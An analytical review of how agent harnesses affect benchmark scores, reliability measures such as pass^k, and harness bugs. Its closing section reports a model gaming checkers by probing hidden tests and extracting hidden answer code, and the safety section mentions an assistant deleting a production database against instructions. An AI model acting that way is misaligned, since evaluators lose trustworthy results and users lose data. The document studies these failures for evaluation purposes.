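A harness therefore has to win all six tasks, a lead of 13 points, to reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level. A split of five to one or wider would happen by chance 22% of the time. With 445 tasks, a comparison is likely to detect a difference of about 5 points. Liu and Han cite a company that advertises that its own harness beats Claude Code by 2.4 points, a lead too small to detect reliably with either set of tasks.

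Even with a large set of tasks, a single run can suggest a harness effect that disappears when more runs are included. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks in three harnesses, and the scores were within 0.2 points of one another. When they repeated the experiment unchanged, mini-swe-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

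### Controlled studies of coding agents

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench Pro. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the harnesses scored 48%, 50% and 50%. With MiniMax M2.5, they scored 38%, 46% and 46%. The largest difference, 8 points, has a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points. The paper's breakdown of failures also shows one or two fewer solved tasks than the reported scores in four of the six model-harness combinations, which is another reason to be cautious about differences this small.

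The study's headline result is that OpenCode used around 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, with both models. But Goose's count looks too low. With Qwen, it averages about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. Each turn normally has to include the instructions and the conversation so far, which would hardly fit in 750 tokens, so Goose may have reported only part of its use. Vats and Golev say token accounting may contribute to the gap, though they consider the ratio robust. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK is more reliable because the study counted their tokens in the same way. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many per solved task with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax, for the same pass rates.

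Arjmandi tested a common belief that a model does best in its own developer's harness. The study ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, then ran each model in deepagents, a neutral harness that works with many providers. The tasks were private, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each model attempted 80 tasks twice in each harness:

| Model | Developer's harness | Neutral harness | Difference | 95% interval |
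|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points | −4.4 to +6.9 |

These intervals are consistent with a real difference of several points in either direction, so the study neither found an advantage nor showed that the harnesses are equal. Task selection also limits the result. Arjmandi deliberately included every task on which the two developers' systems had disagreed in an earlier test, and these tasks made up 30% of the final set, compared with 9% of the full collection.

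The near-zero average for Opus 4.8 hides two large differences. On 61 tasks from real company codebases, it did 9.0 points worse in Anthropic's harness than in the neutral one (interval −17.2 to −0.8). On 19 programming contest problems, it did 23.7 points better (interval +2.6 to +44.7). Weighted by the number of tasks, these almost cancel:

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.25

When Arjmandi randomly shuffled the labels "company" and "contest" among the tasks, a contrast this large appeared only 0.3% of the time. But Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, and doesn't know how many other divisions were candidates. Anyone who looks at enough divisions will eventually find a large contrast by chance. The pattern is worth testing on new tasks, but it isn't yet a good reason to pick a harness.

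Pass rates also don't show how often each harness ran out of time. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever code existed by then. With Opus 4.8, the neutral harness hit this limit in 32 of its 160 runs, and Anthropic's harness hit it in one. Eleven of the 32 had already produced a correct solution, so they counted as successes although the agent was still working. The scores therefore overstate how well the neutral harness would serve a user who waits for the agent to finish.

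The neutral harness also cost more per solved task, 1.3 to 1.6 times as much with Opus 4.8 and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. The August version of Arjmandi's paper had put these ratios at 2.6 and 1.8 because it counted some cached tokens twice. Cached tokens are text that the provider already processed in an earlier call and charges less for, and they make up most of an agent's input. Software differs in whether the input total it reports includes them. Arjmandi's program added them to every Anthropic-style record, including records from the neutral harness whose totals already included them. An input of 1,000 tokens, 950 of them cached, was counted as 1,950.

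Even the corrected figures for Opus 4.8 are uncertain. Anthropic billed about $288 more than the recorded use, and 58 runs left no record. Depending on which harness incurred the unrecorded cost, the cost ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, so the neutral harness might have been cheaper.

### Changing the harness or running it again

Liu and Han's study is the most useful of the three because it measures how much results vary between identical runs. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode, and repeated at least some runs for every model. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome for a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%.

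Four of the models also ran on the larger set:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.1% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 78.2% | 69.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 93.1% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 79.3% | 71.5%, 70.3% |
| OpenCode | 93.4% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 70.1% | 66.6% |

(Two figures in a cell are repeated runs. The Opus column covers only the 391 tasks that the model completed in every harness.)

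Averaged over the four models, Claude Code led mini-swe-agent by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. That is a small difference, given that Claude Code is a full commercial product and mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line.

OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B was an exception, scoring 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses, which is more than luck would explain. OpenCode's limit on the length of a single reply cut the model off in 34 attempts, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code's own limit cut the model off in 52 attempts, but Claude Code then prompted it to continue. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The improvement is probably real, although it is not statistically significant.

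OpenCode was the best harness for another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both of its OpenCode runs, compared with 21 and 20 in mini-swe-agent. On the larger set of tasks, OpenCode's lead shrank to under 2 points. A developer who tested OpenCode with one of these models and then switched to the other would have been misled about how well it would perform.

*Pairing Matters* (2026) describes a similar unevenness among lightweight agents. Qwen3-Coder solved 79 tasks in at least one of six harnesses, but only 5 in all six. GLM-4.7-F solved 62 in at least one and 15 in all six. Some of this variation would also appear across six runs of a single harness, so the differences between harnesses can't explain all of it.

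Costs varied more than scores in Liu and Han's runs, but again only with some models. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode and succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts, compared with 36 for OpenCode. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-swe-agent sends about 800. Yet mini-swe-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps in it instead of 104 and the conversation kept growing.

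### CORE-Bench's rise from 42% to 78%

Some differences in score between harnesses are much too large to be due to chance. In CORE-Bench, agents must reproduce the results of published scientific papers using the papers' code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project, built a harness called CORE-Agent to compare models under the same conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent and 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the model in Claude Code.

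The evaluators checked this result and published their own account in December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. They also found that the grading had rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences, and that some tasks were vague enough that a valid reading counted as wrong. After checking by hand, they marked eight of the model's answers as correct. They also removed one task because its dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the Claude Code score to 95%.

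The account gives no corrected score for CORE-Agent, so its 42% should be compared with the 78% that also used the original grading, not with the 95%. The percentages fit a set of 45 tasks, which makes the gap 16 tasks. If CORE-Bench is about as noisy as Liu and Han's 45 coding tasks, where two runs disagreed on about six, that gap must be mostly real.

Other Claude models show a less consistent pattern:

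| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1's better result in CORE-Agent is a difference of about four tasks, so it could easily be chance. The evaluators offer two explanations for the pattern but don't know which is right. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped older models and hindered newer ones.

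Claude Code's higher score can't be explained by a bigger budget, because its run with Opus 4.5 cost about half as much as CORE-Agent's. The Claude Code run cost $87.16, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page, and the CORE-Agent run cost $168.99, according to its *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page. The actual bills were probably lower, since these figures leave out the discount for cached text, according to the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page.

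### Why the gaps differ so much

The controlled studies mostly compared good harnesses with one another. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent all let a model run commands, see the output and try again. They score about the same, as we would expect if that loop provides most of the benefit. These studies therefore provide little evidence about the value of having a harness at all, but a model that couldn't open files would do very badly on the same tasks.

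Large gaps tend to appear when the weaker harness lacks something the task requires, as with the ARC-AGI-3 harness that discarded the model's reasoning and the legal harness that overwrote its own documents. Liu and Han cite a comparison by Zheng, Han and colleagues in which a single harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Researchers who saw only the 19.1% could easily have blamed the harness's design for a problem with the connection.

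The gain from a harness can also depend on the size of the context window. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two versions of a harness that differed only in that one shortened old tool results as the window filled up and responded when the model repeated itself or stalled. With a window of 20,480 tokens, these additions raised the number of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169, a gain of 17 percentage points. According to Arjmandi's summary, they made almost no difference with a wide window.

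The type of task matters for the same reason. In *LongHarness Bench*, the choice of harness mattered far more for finding contradictory memos than for tracing a calculation. Vats and Golev also saw hints of this. On tasks that required writing a program from scratch, OpenHands-SDK passed 69% of attempts and the other harnesses passed 38%, but with only 16 attempts each, the difference could be luck.

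Training can also make a model depend on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, who found that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another. The scores of models without this training varied much less between harnesses. These results make it more plausible that Anthropic tuned its models for Claude Code. If a model learns to rely on certain tools, the points it loses without them depend on both the model and the harness, so there is no correct way to divide them between the two.

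### Do stronger models need harnesses less?

Ramp, a business software company, ran coding models in their developers' own harnesses and in a generic harness that offered only a command line. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared the results with each model's score on a general intelligence index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. These are the three models that lost the most in the generic harness and the three that lost the least:

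| Model | Intelligence index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |

Across the 13 models, those with a higher index tended to lose less. The index accounts for about 30% of the variation in losses, and a trend this strong would appear by chance about 5% of the time (*p* = 0.051). This suggests a relationship, but the sample is small, and GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder had very different losses despite having almost the same index.

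The developer may matter as much as the model's strength. Two of the three biggest losses were for OpenAI models, and the two strongest models in the table come from Anthropic. OpenAI's harness may be better, or OpenAI may train its models more closely to that harness. Comparing models from one developer partly avoids this problem. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5 scored 25% higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. For the newer GPT-5.4, the gap was 4%.

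The gain from a harness can shrink as models improve, even if the harness stays just as effective. Suppose a harness fixes half of a model's failures. A model that solves 50% of the tasks rises to 75%, a gain of 25 points, while a stronger model that solves 90% rises to 95%, a gain of only 5. This can't explain why the better harness didn't help Fable 5.2, because the model failed to solve more than a quarter of Ramp's tasks in both harnesses, which left plenty of room for improvement.

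The harness's share of the gain also depends on which part of the harness is considered. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in 176 settings, varying planning, tools and context management separately. Planning made weaker models more accurate, but with stronger ones it mostly saved money. Ready-made tools helped models that were bad at using a command line, while models that were good at it did well with the command line alone, at much lower cost. Context management became more valuable as the context window got smaller, mainly because it kept the conversation from overflowing the window.

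So better models seem to need less advice and fewer special tools, but they still need memory. GPT-6 Astra, a very strong model, gained 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness stopped discarding its history. On CORE-Bench, the newest of the four models gained the most from a change of harness.

### Training the harness into the model

A developer can also try to train a model to do as well without a harness as it does with one. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes one such method, on-policy harness self-distillation. Distillation usually means training one model, the student, to imitate a teacher. A student trained only on the teacher's answers gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher makes different ones. On-policy methods address this by training the student on text it produces.

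In harness self-distillation, the teacher is the base model running inside a harness. The teacher turns the student's own attempts into worked examples, which are used to train the student to respond the same way without the harness. If the training succeeded completely, putting the harness back would add nothing. When Gai and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on transcripts from its harness, the model retained only part of the harness's gain.

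Training has taught models techniques that harnesses used to supply, such as chain of thought. Models can also learn planning, self-criticism and backtracking, because these are patterns in text. But training can't give a model the result of a test that nobody has run, a game board that the harness has deleted, or a second independent attempt within a single reply.

People who build harnesses reply that there will always be something new to add. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani argues that engineers too often blame the model for a failure and wait for the next version, when they could fix the cause in the harness straight away. Osmani concludes that "most of the actual leverage" is in the harness rather than the model.

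*How good is your harness?* provides the best statistical support for this by separating the effects of models and harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores. Choosing the best harness raised scores about as much as choosing the best model, and some harnesses suited some models better than others. Liu and Han found a much smaller harness effect, perhaps partly because they compared three well-developed products, while a wider range of harnesses is likely to include some poor ones. A large spread between harnesses at one time also doesn't show that a particular harness will keep its lead when the next model arrives.

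On ARC-AGI-3, retained reasoning and compaction helped GPT-5.6 Sol and still added about 30 points for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which is some evidence that gains from a harness can persist across successive models. But these gains came from giving the models back a history that OpenAI had trained them to use, so they don't show that a new reasoning strategy will help every new model.

Ordinary product development has produced smaller gains. Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who ran 35 consecutive releases of one coding harness with the same model. The score didn't improve significantly, and token use nearly doubled. In a smaller check of their own, Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, and it scored within one task of its result in the current version.

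## How consistently a wrapped model succeeds

Claude Opus 5 got nearly the same score in two versions of Claude Code, but a model can get the same score twice by solving different tasks. When Liu and Han repeated coding runs without changing anything, the outcome changed on about 13% of the hardest tasks. Someone who gives an agent one particular job can't tell from an average over many tasks whether it will do that job every time.

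### At least once or every time

pass^*k* is a stricter relative of pass@*k*. It is the chance that all *k* runs succeed, instead of at least one. If an agent has the same chance *p* of solving a task on every run, and the runs are independent, the two are

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 99.9997% chance (1 − 0.2^8) of solving it at least once in eight tries, but only about a 17% chance (0.8^8) of solving it all eight times. The metric called pass^*k* measures the chance of succeeding on all *k* tries.

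For refund requests, pass^*k* is the better measure, because each customer gets only one attempt and a company that handles eight requests needs all eight to go right.

Three agents can have the same average on 100 tasks and still differ widely:

| Agent | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |
| Solves 50 tasks always and 50 tasks 60% of the time | 80% | over 99.9% | 51% |
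| Solves 80 tasks always and 20 never | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An average of 80% is therefore compatible with any pass^8 from 17% to 80%. A company using the agent in the bottom row can find the 20 tasks that always fail and give them to a person. The agent in the top row also fails about 20 tasks on any given day, but which ones it fails varies. It would still be the better choice with a reliable checker and enough retries, because it can solve every task.

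To estimate pass^*k* from *n* runs with *c* successes, divide the number of ways to choose *k* successes by the number of ways to choose any *k* runs:

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If four of five runs succeed, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 64%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average.

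### Customer service in τ-bench

pass^*k* comes from τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. The agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop. It talks to a customer, follows a written policy, and uses tools that read and change a database. In one airline task, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles, or else to cancel and rebook. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets and forbids cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking. This customer booked the previous evening, so the agent must refuse the change but can still cancel.

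A language model plays the customer, so the conversation can go differently on each run. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) identifies this variation as a key difficulty of the benchmark and introduces IRMA, a harness of several agents designed to be more reliable despite it. Other benchmarks have adopted pass^*k*. CAR-bench, a 2026 agent competition, ranks entries in one of its tracks partly by pass^3.

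Of the 50 original airline tasks, 24 had errors, such as answer keys that broke the airline's policy. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench uses the other 26. In March 2026, the best agent on the page averaged 83.1%, with an "outcome consistency" of 0.77. The page doesn't list pass^*k*, but we can work out a range. All the outcome consistency scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 26, so they almost certainly give the share of tasks that had the same result in all five runs, which is 20 tasks for the best agent.

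An average of 83.1% means 108 successes in 130 runs. The six inconsistent tasks can account for at most four successes each, or 24 in total, so at least 84 came from tasks that the agent solved every time. That takes at least 17 tasks. The best agent therefore solved between 17 and 20 of the 26 tasks every time, a pass^5 of 65% to 77%.

The same calculation for two weaker agents reverses their order:

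| Average | Tasks with the same result five times | Tasks solved five times |
|---|---|---|
| 65.4% | 8 of 26 | 3 to 8 |
| 59.2% | 17 of 26 | 9 to 13 |

The agent with the lower average had more tasks that it solved on every attempt. Ranking the agents by average alone would have hidden this large difference in consistency. The test had only 26 tasks, so the exact numbers could easily change on a new set.

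### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Princeton's leaderboard grew out of a broader study. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures:

| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of actions, take them in the same order, and use similar resources |
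| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a Brier score that reflects both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the harm is |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of the 26 airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing, files and reasoning over several steps. Where possible, they set the temperature to zero to remove deliberate randomness. Outcomes still varied, because small rounding differences on the provider's servers can change which token the model picks.

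The published study calculates outcome consistency as the average over tasks of

(2*p̂* − 1)²

where *p̂* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. (The March leaderboard seems to have used an earlier, stricter formula that gave no partial credit.) Five failures also score 1, so an agent can be consistent by always failing. On Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* page, an agent that solved only 20.0% of the tasks has an outcome consistency of 0.72, while one that solved 74.7% has 0.64.

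Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that better models don't automatically become more reliable. Their data support this, but the overall score probably understates the progress in reliability. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and a weak agent can score well on consistency by failing every time. Robustness scores were already close to 1 for most models, so they had little room to rise. On the March τ-bench page, accuracy ranged from 32.1% to 83.1%, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.68 to 0.88.

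The separate measures are more informative. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions on each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Consistency also varied with the type of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a combined consistency of 0.84 on one of the two benchmarks and 0.61 on the other.

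Most agents coped well with technical faults, which the researchers injected with a probability of 20%, but reworded instructions caused more trouble. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction. On Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* page, one agent kept 89% of its normal 71.5% accuracy, or about 64%, when instructions were reworded. Another kept only 70% of a much lower score. Rewording did less damage on τ-bench, where the tools allow only a few sensible actions, than on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a completely different web search.

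Predictability matters if a company wants an agent to hand uncertain cases to a person. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Recent models, especially Claude models, gave confidence ratings that were closer to their overall success rate, but the ratings weren't always better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. One measure of this is how often, across all pairs of one success and one failure, the success had the higher confidence. Random guessing scores 0.5. The best agent on the March τ-bench page scored 0.68, and five of the 13 agents scored below 0.5.

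The safety measures account for how serious a failure is. Accuracy and pass^*k* count misnaming a folder the same as deleting a production database, which Replit's AI assistant did despite instructions not to. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. A model judged these cases, so the counts are as uncertain as other model judgments.

Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Below 100%, accuracy doesn't fully measure consistency, as the two weaker airline agents show. An important limit here is that the study used only one harness for each benchmark, so it can't show how much of the inconsistency came from the harness.

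### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Some of the inconsistency is already in the base model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, without tools or agent harnesses, on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

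The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and across all the variants in a question family, they averaged 85.8%. The highest score was 92.4%, from a model that Faisal (2026) identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. All five got at least one answer right in every family, so they seem to have the necessary abilities but don't always use them.

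Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weak points and its percentages don't apply to easy questions in general. But such errors could still have a large effect on a harness. If an agent has to read ten pictures correctly to finish a job, and gets each one right 97% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only 74% of the time.

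Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. A harness that prompts the same model to reason again about a picture may therefore get the same wrong answer.

### What votes, checks and long chains do

Some harness mechanisms can greatly reduce variation. Take a task with two possible answers that a model gets right 80% of the time, and assume that its mistakes are independent:

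| Method | Average calls | Success on one run | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 80% | 17% |
| Majority of five votes | 5 | 94% | 62% |
| Up to three tries with a perfect checker | 1.24 | 99.2% | 94% |

The checker succeeds much more often than the vote and makes about a quarter as many calls, because it stops at the first right answer. In the remaining 0.8% of runs it produces no answer, where a vote would produce a wrong one. Real checkers make mistakes, and the answers in a real vote share errors, so both gains will usually be smaller.

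Voting can also make an agent more consistent but less useful. If the model usually gets a two-answer question wrong, voting makes the agent give the wrong answer more often.

Long chains reduce reliability, because every step is another chance to fail. If each of 100 steps works 99% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 37% of the time, as in the Hanoi example, and the chance of eight such runs all succeeding is about 1 in 3,100. MAKER avoided this by voting on every move.

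Few studies have run the same model repeatedly with and without a harness to measure how its consistency changes. The closest evidence comes from experiments that had another purpose. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on legal cases and reported pass@64, the share solved at least once in 64 attempts, and pass@1, the share solved in a single attempt. The gap between the two was 34 points with the simple harness and 12 with the optimised one, so the model was much more consistent on the cases it could solve at least occasionally. On the chemistry dataset, the gap stayed at about 22 points with both harnesses.

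Fox and colleagues' searchable log is another example, with five perfect runs out of five on the maze game m0r0. These results suggest that a good harness can make a model much more consistent, but they come from a few tasks. Nobody seems to have measured the effect across a wide range of models and harnesses.

### Cost and time vary too

A harness can get the right answer every time and still take an unpredictable amount of time. Suppose a loop repeats until an answer passes, and each independent try has a 20% chance of passing. Tasks take five tries on average, and 59% take four or fewer, but about 5% take 14 or more and about 1% take at least 21. A limit based on the average would be far too low for those tasks.

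Real agents can vary more than this because the cost of each try also changes, as it did with recursive language models. Rabanser and colleagues found high variation in resource use, especially on GAIA, where most models' costs became less predictable as tasks got harder. Gemini and many Claude models took many more actions on the hard tasks.

A time limit caps the cost of a run but can make it unclear what counts as a success. Across all the models and harnesses in Arjmandi's study, 81 runs hit the 20-minute limit, and 22 of them still counted as solved.

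The harness also influences how a run stalls. Vats and Golev found that OpenHands-SDK tended to get stuck checking its work or use up its turns, while OpenCode tended to idle until it ran out of time. Each pattern appeared with both models they tested, so the harness probably causes it. They point out that turns without any action make the developer wait as well as using tokens.

### What to report beside the average

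How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant under review, yet unacceptable if it acts alone. In either case, whoever deploys the agent can publish several figures that an average leaves out.

The most basic measure of consistency is the result of repeated runs on each task, reported as pass^*k* as well as the mean. A few runs per task are enough to compare agents over a whole benchmark, but they provide little information about any single task. An agent with a true success rate of 55% will succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that an agent fails a particular task less than 1% of the time, a deployer would need about 300 successes in a row. Running that many trials is practical for a cheap, common request, but not for a coding job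 that costs $7 per attempt.

The deployer should also rerun the tasks with reworded inputs, preferably in real users' words, and report the lowest score as well as the average. Regular retesting matters too, because databases, tools and document formats change after an agent is deployed.

The 95th or 99th percentile and the maximum are more useful than the mean alone for measuring cost and delay. These figures need to include failed runs, because a customer also pays for a run that uses its whole budget and returns nothing. The resource measure in the reliability study includes only successful runs, which keeps variation in cost separate from variation in success.

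Finally, a report should count wrong answers separately from runs that end without an answer. Suppose one agent gets 85 of 100 tasks right and 15 wrong, while another gets 78 right and 2 wrong, and stops without an answer on 20. The second agent leaves more work for people, but makes far fewer mistakes that someone has to find and undo. Reporting only the success rate would make it look worse, even for jobs where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

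## Failures that the harness itself introduces

A fault in the harness can make an agent return a wrong answer, or none, even when the model could have done the task.

### Lost state, bad parsing and timeouts

In the spring of 2026, many people who used Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. One of them began as a way to save money. Cached input makes the next call cheaper, but the cache expires after a pause. On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change that would delete the model's older reasoning when someone returned after more than an hour, because it had to process the whole conversation again anyway. In outline, the faulty code behaved like this:

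```
if idle_minutes > 60:
    drop_old_reasoning = true
reply = call_model(history, drop_old_reasoning)
```

Nothing set the flag back to false, so Claude Code kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model continued editing files with no record of why it had chosen those edits, much like GPT-5.6 Sol in the ARC-AGI-3 harness that discarded its reasoning. The deletions also stopped later requests from matching the cache, which Anthropic thinks is why some people reached their usage limits early.

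The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10. A test for this fault is easy to write in hindsight. It would set the clock forward an hour, take three more turns, and check that the third request still contains the reasoning from the first.

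Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, looked for faults that appear only when a model gives a certain kind of reply and the harness handles it badly. They read 3,037 well-discussed bug reports from four open-source projects and found 255:

| What the user sees | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong result with no warning | 108 | Codex compacted a conversation, left out the edits it had made, and started a new plan |
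| A crash | 71 | LangChain's parser failed when the model replied with a greeting |
| A raw error message | 34 | CrewAI ran a tool without a required argument |
| Endless retries | 33 | Gemini CLI kept trying to replace text that wasn't in the file |
| A hang | 9 | Codex kept waiting for output after a command timed out |

These counts don't show how often each fault happens in use, since people can only report what they notice. Silent errors are probably even more common than the table suggests.

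The same model mistake can have different results in different harnesses. When models supplied bad arguments to a tool, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases, while Gemini CLI went into a retry loop in 13 of 29. A common remedy is to validate the arguments before running the tool. Another is to use a more tolerant parser, such as one that strips a stray label from the front of a database query. But a tolerant parser can also let wrong answers through. MAKER got better results by discarding badly formatted replies, because they were more likely to be wrong.

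Harnesses often lose state through compaction, and the loss can be hard to diagnose. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna improve its own harness. Luna added a compaction step that could delete anything except the system prompt and the task description. Runs then got longer because the model had to look up information it had lost. Luna mistook the extra steps for useless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds. In customer tasks, the harness also deleted the customer's requests, and the model inspected the environment until time ran out. The final average score was 9.23 points below the original harness's.

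Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a sturdier way to store the record of a session. An early version kept the record in the same container (an isolated environment on a server) as the model's harness and working files, so the session was lost if the container failed. Anthropic moved the record into a permanent log outside both the harness and the container. After a crash, a new copy of the harness reads the log and resumes from the last event. Compaction can still remove material from the prompt, but the harness can fetch it again from the log, as in PRO-LONG.

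A harness can hang even after a command times out. In the Codex hang, the harness stopped the main process, but a child process kept the output channel open, so the harness waited indefinitely for the output to end. Stopping every process the command started would fix this.

A harness can also throw away finished work. Arjmandi's original plan would have counted every timeout as a failure. Under that rule, the neutral harness would have lost 11 of its 80 successes with Claude Opus 4.8 and finished more than 5 points behind Anthropic's harness instead of 1 point ahead. To avoid this, a harness can save its best checked answer as it runs and return it at the limit, marked as coming from an unfinished run.

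### Passing the check without doing the task

A harness with no bugs can still return bad work if its checker accepts answers that don't do the task. Gaming the checker raises *f* in the earlier formula for accepted answers, which is the chance that a wrong answer passes.

*Sol loves to cheat* (jumploops, August 2026) describes a harness with a supervisor that can only read files and call other agents. The supervisor asks a worker agent for a design, then a detailed plan, then the work itself. The harness scored 94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the developer then found that GPT-5.6 Sol had started to cheat. The developer also admits that tuning the harness came uncomfortably close to hacking the benchmark, so the score is weak evidence of how good the harness is.

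The supervisor gave little protection because it tended to accept whatever the worker reported. Adding another agent to read the worker's reasoning and list its assumptions helped a little, but this was slow and found problems only afterwards. The worker was better at listing its decisions than its uncertainties because it was too confident to treat its assumptions as open questions. These checks do not replace an independent test of the finished work.

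METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had similar trouble with the same model, detecting a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

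| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
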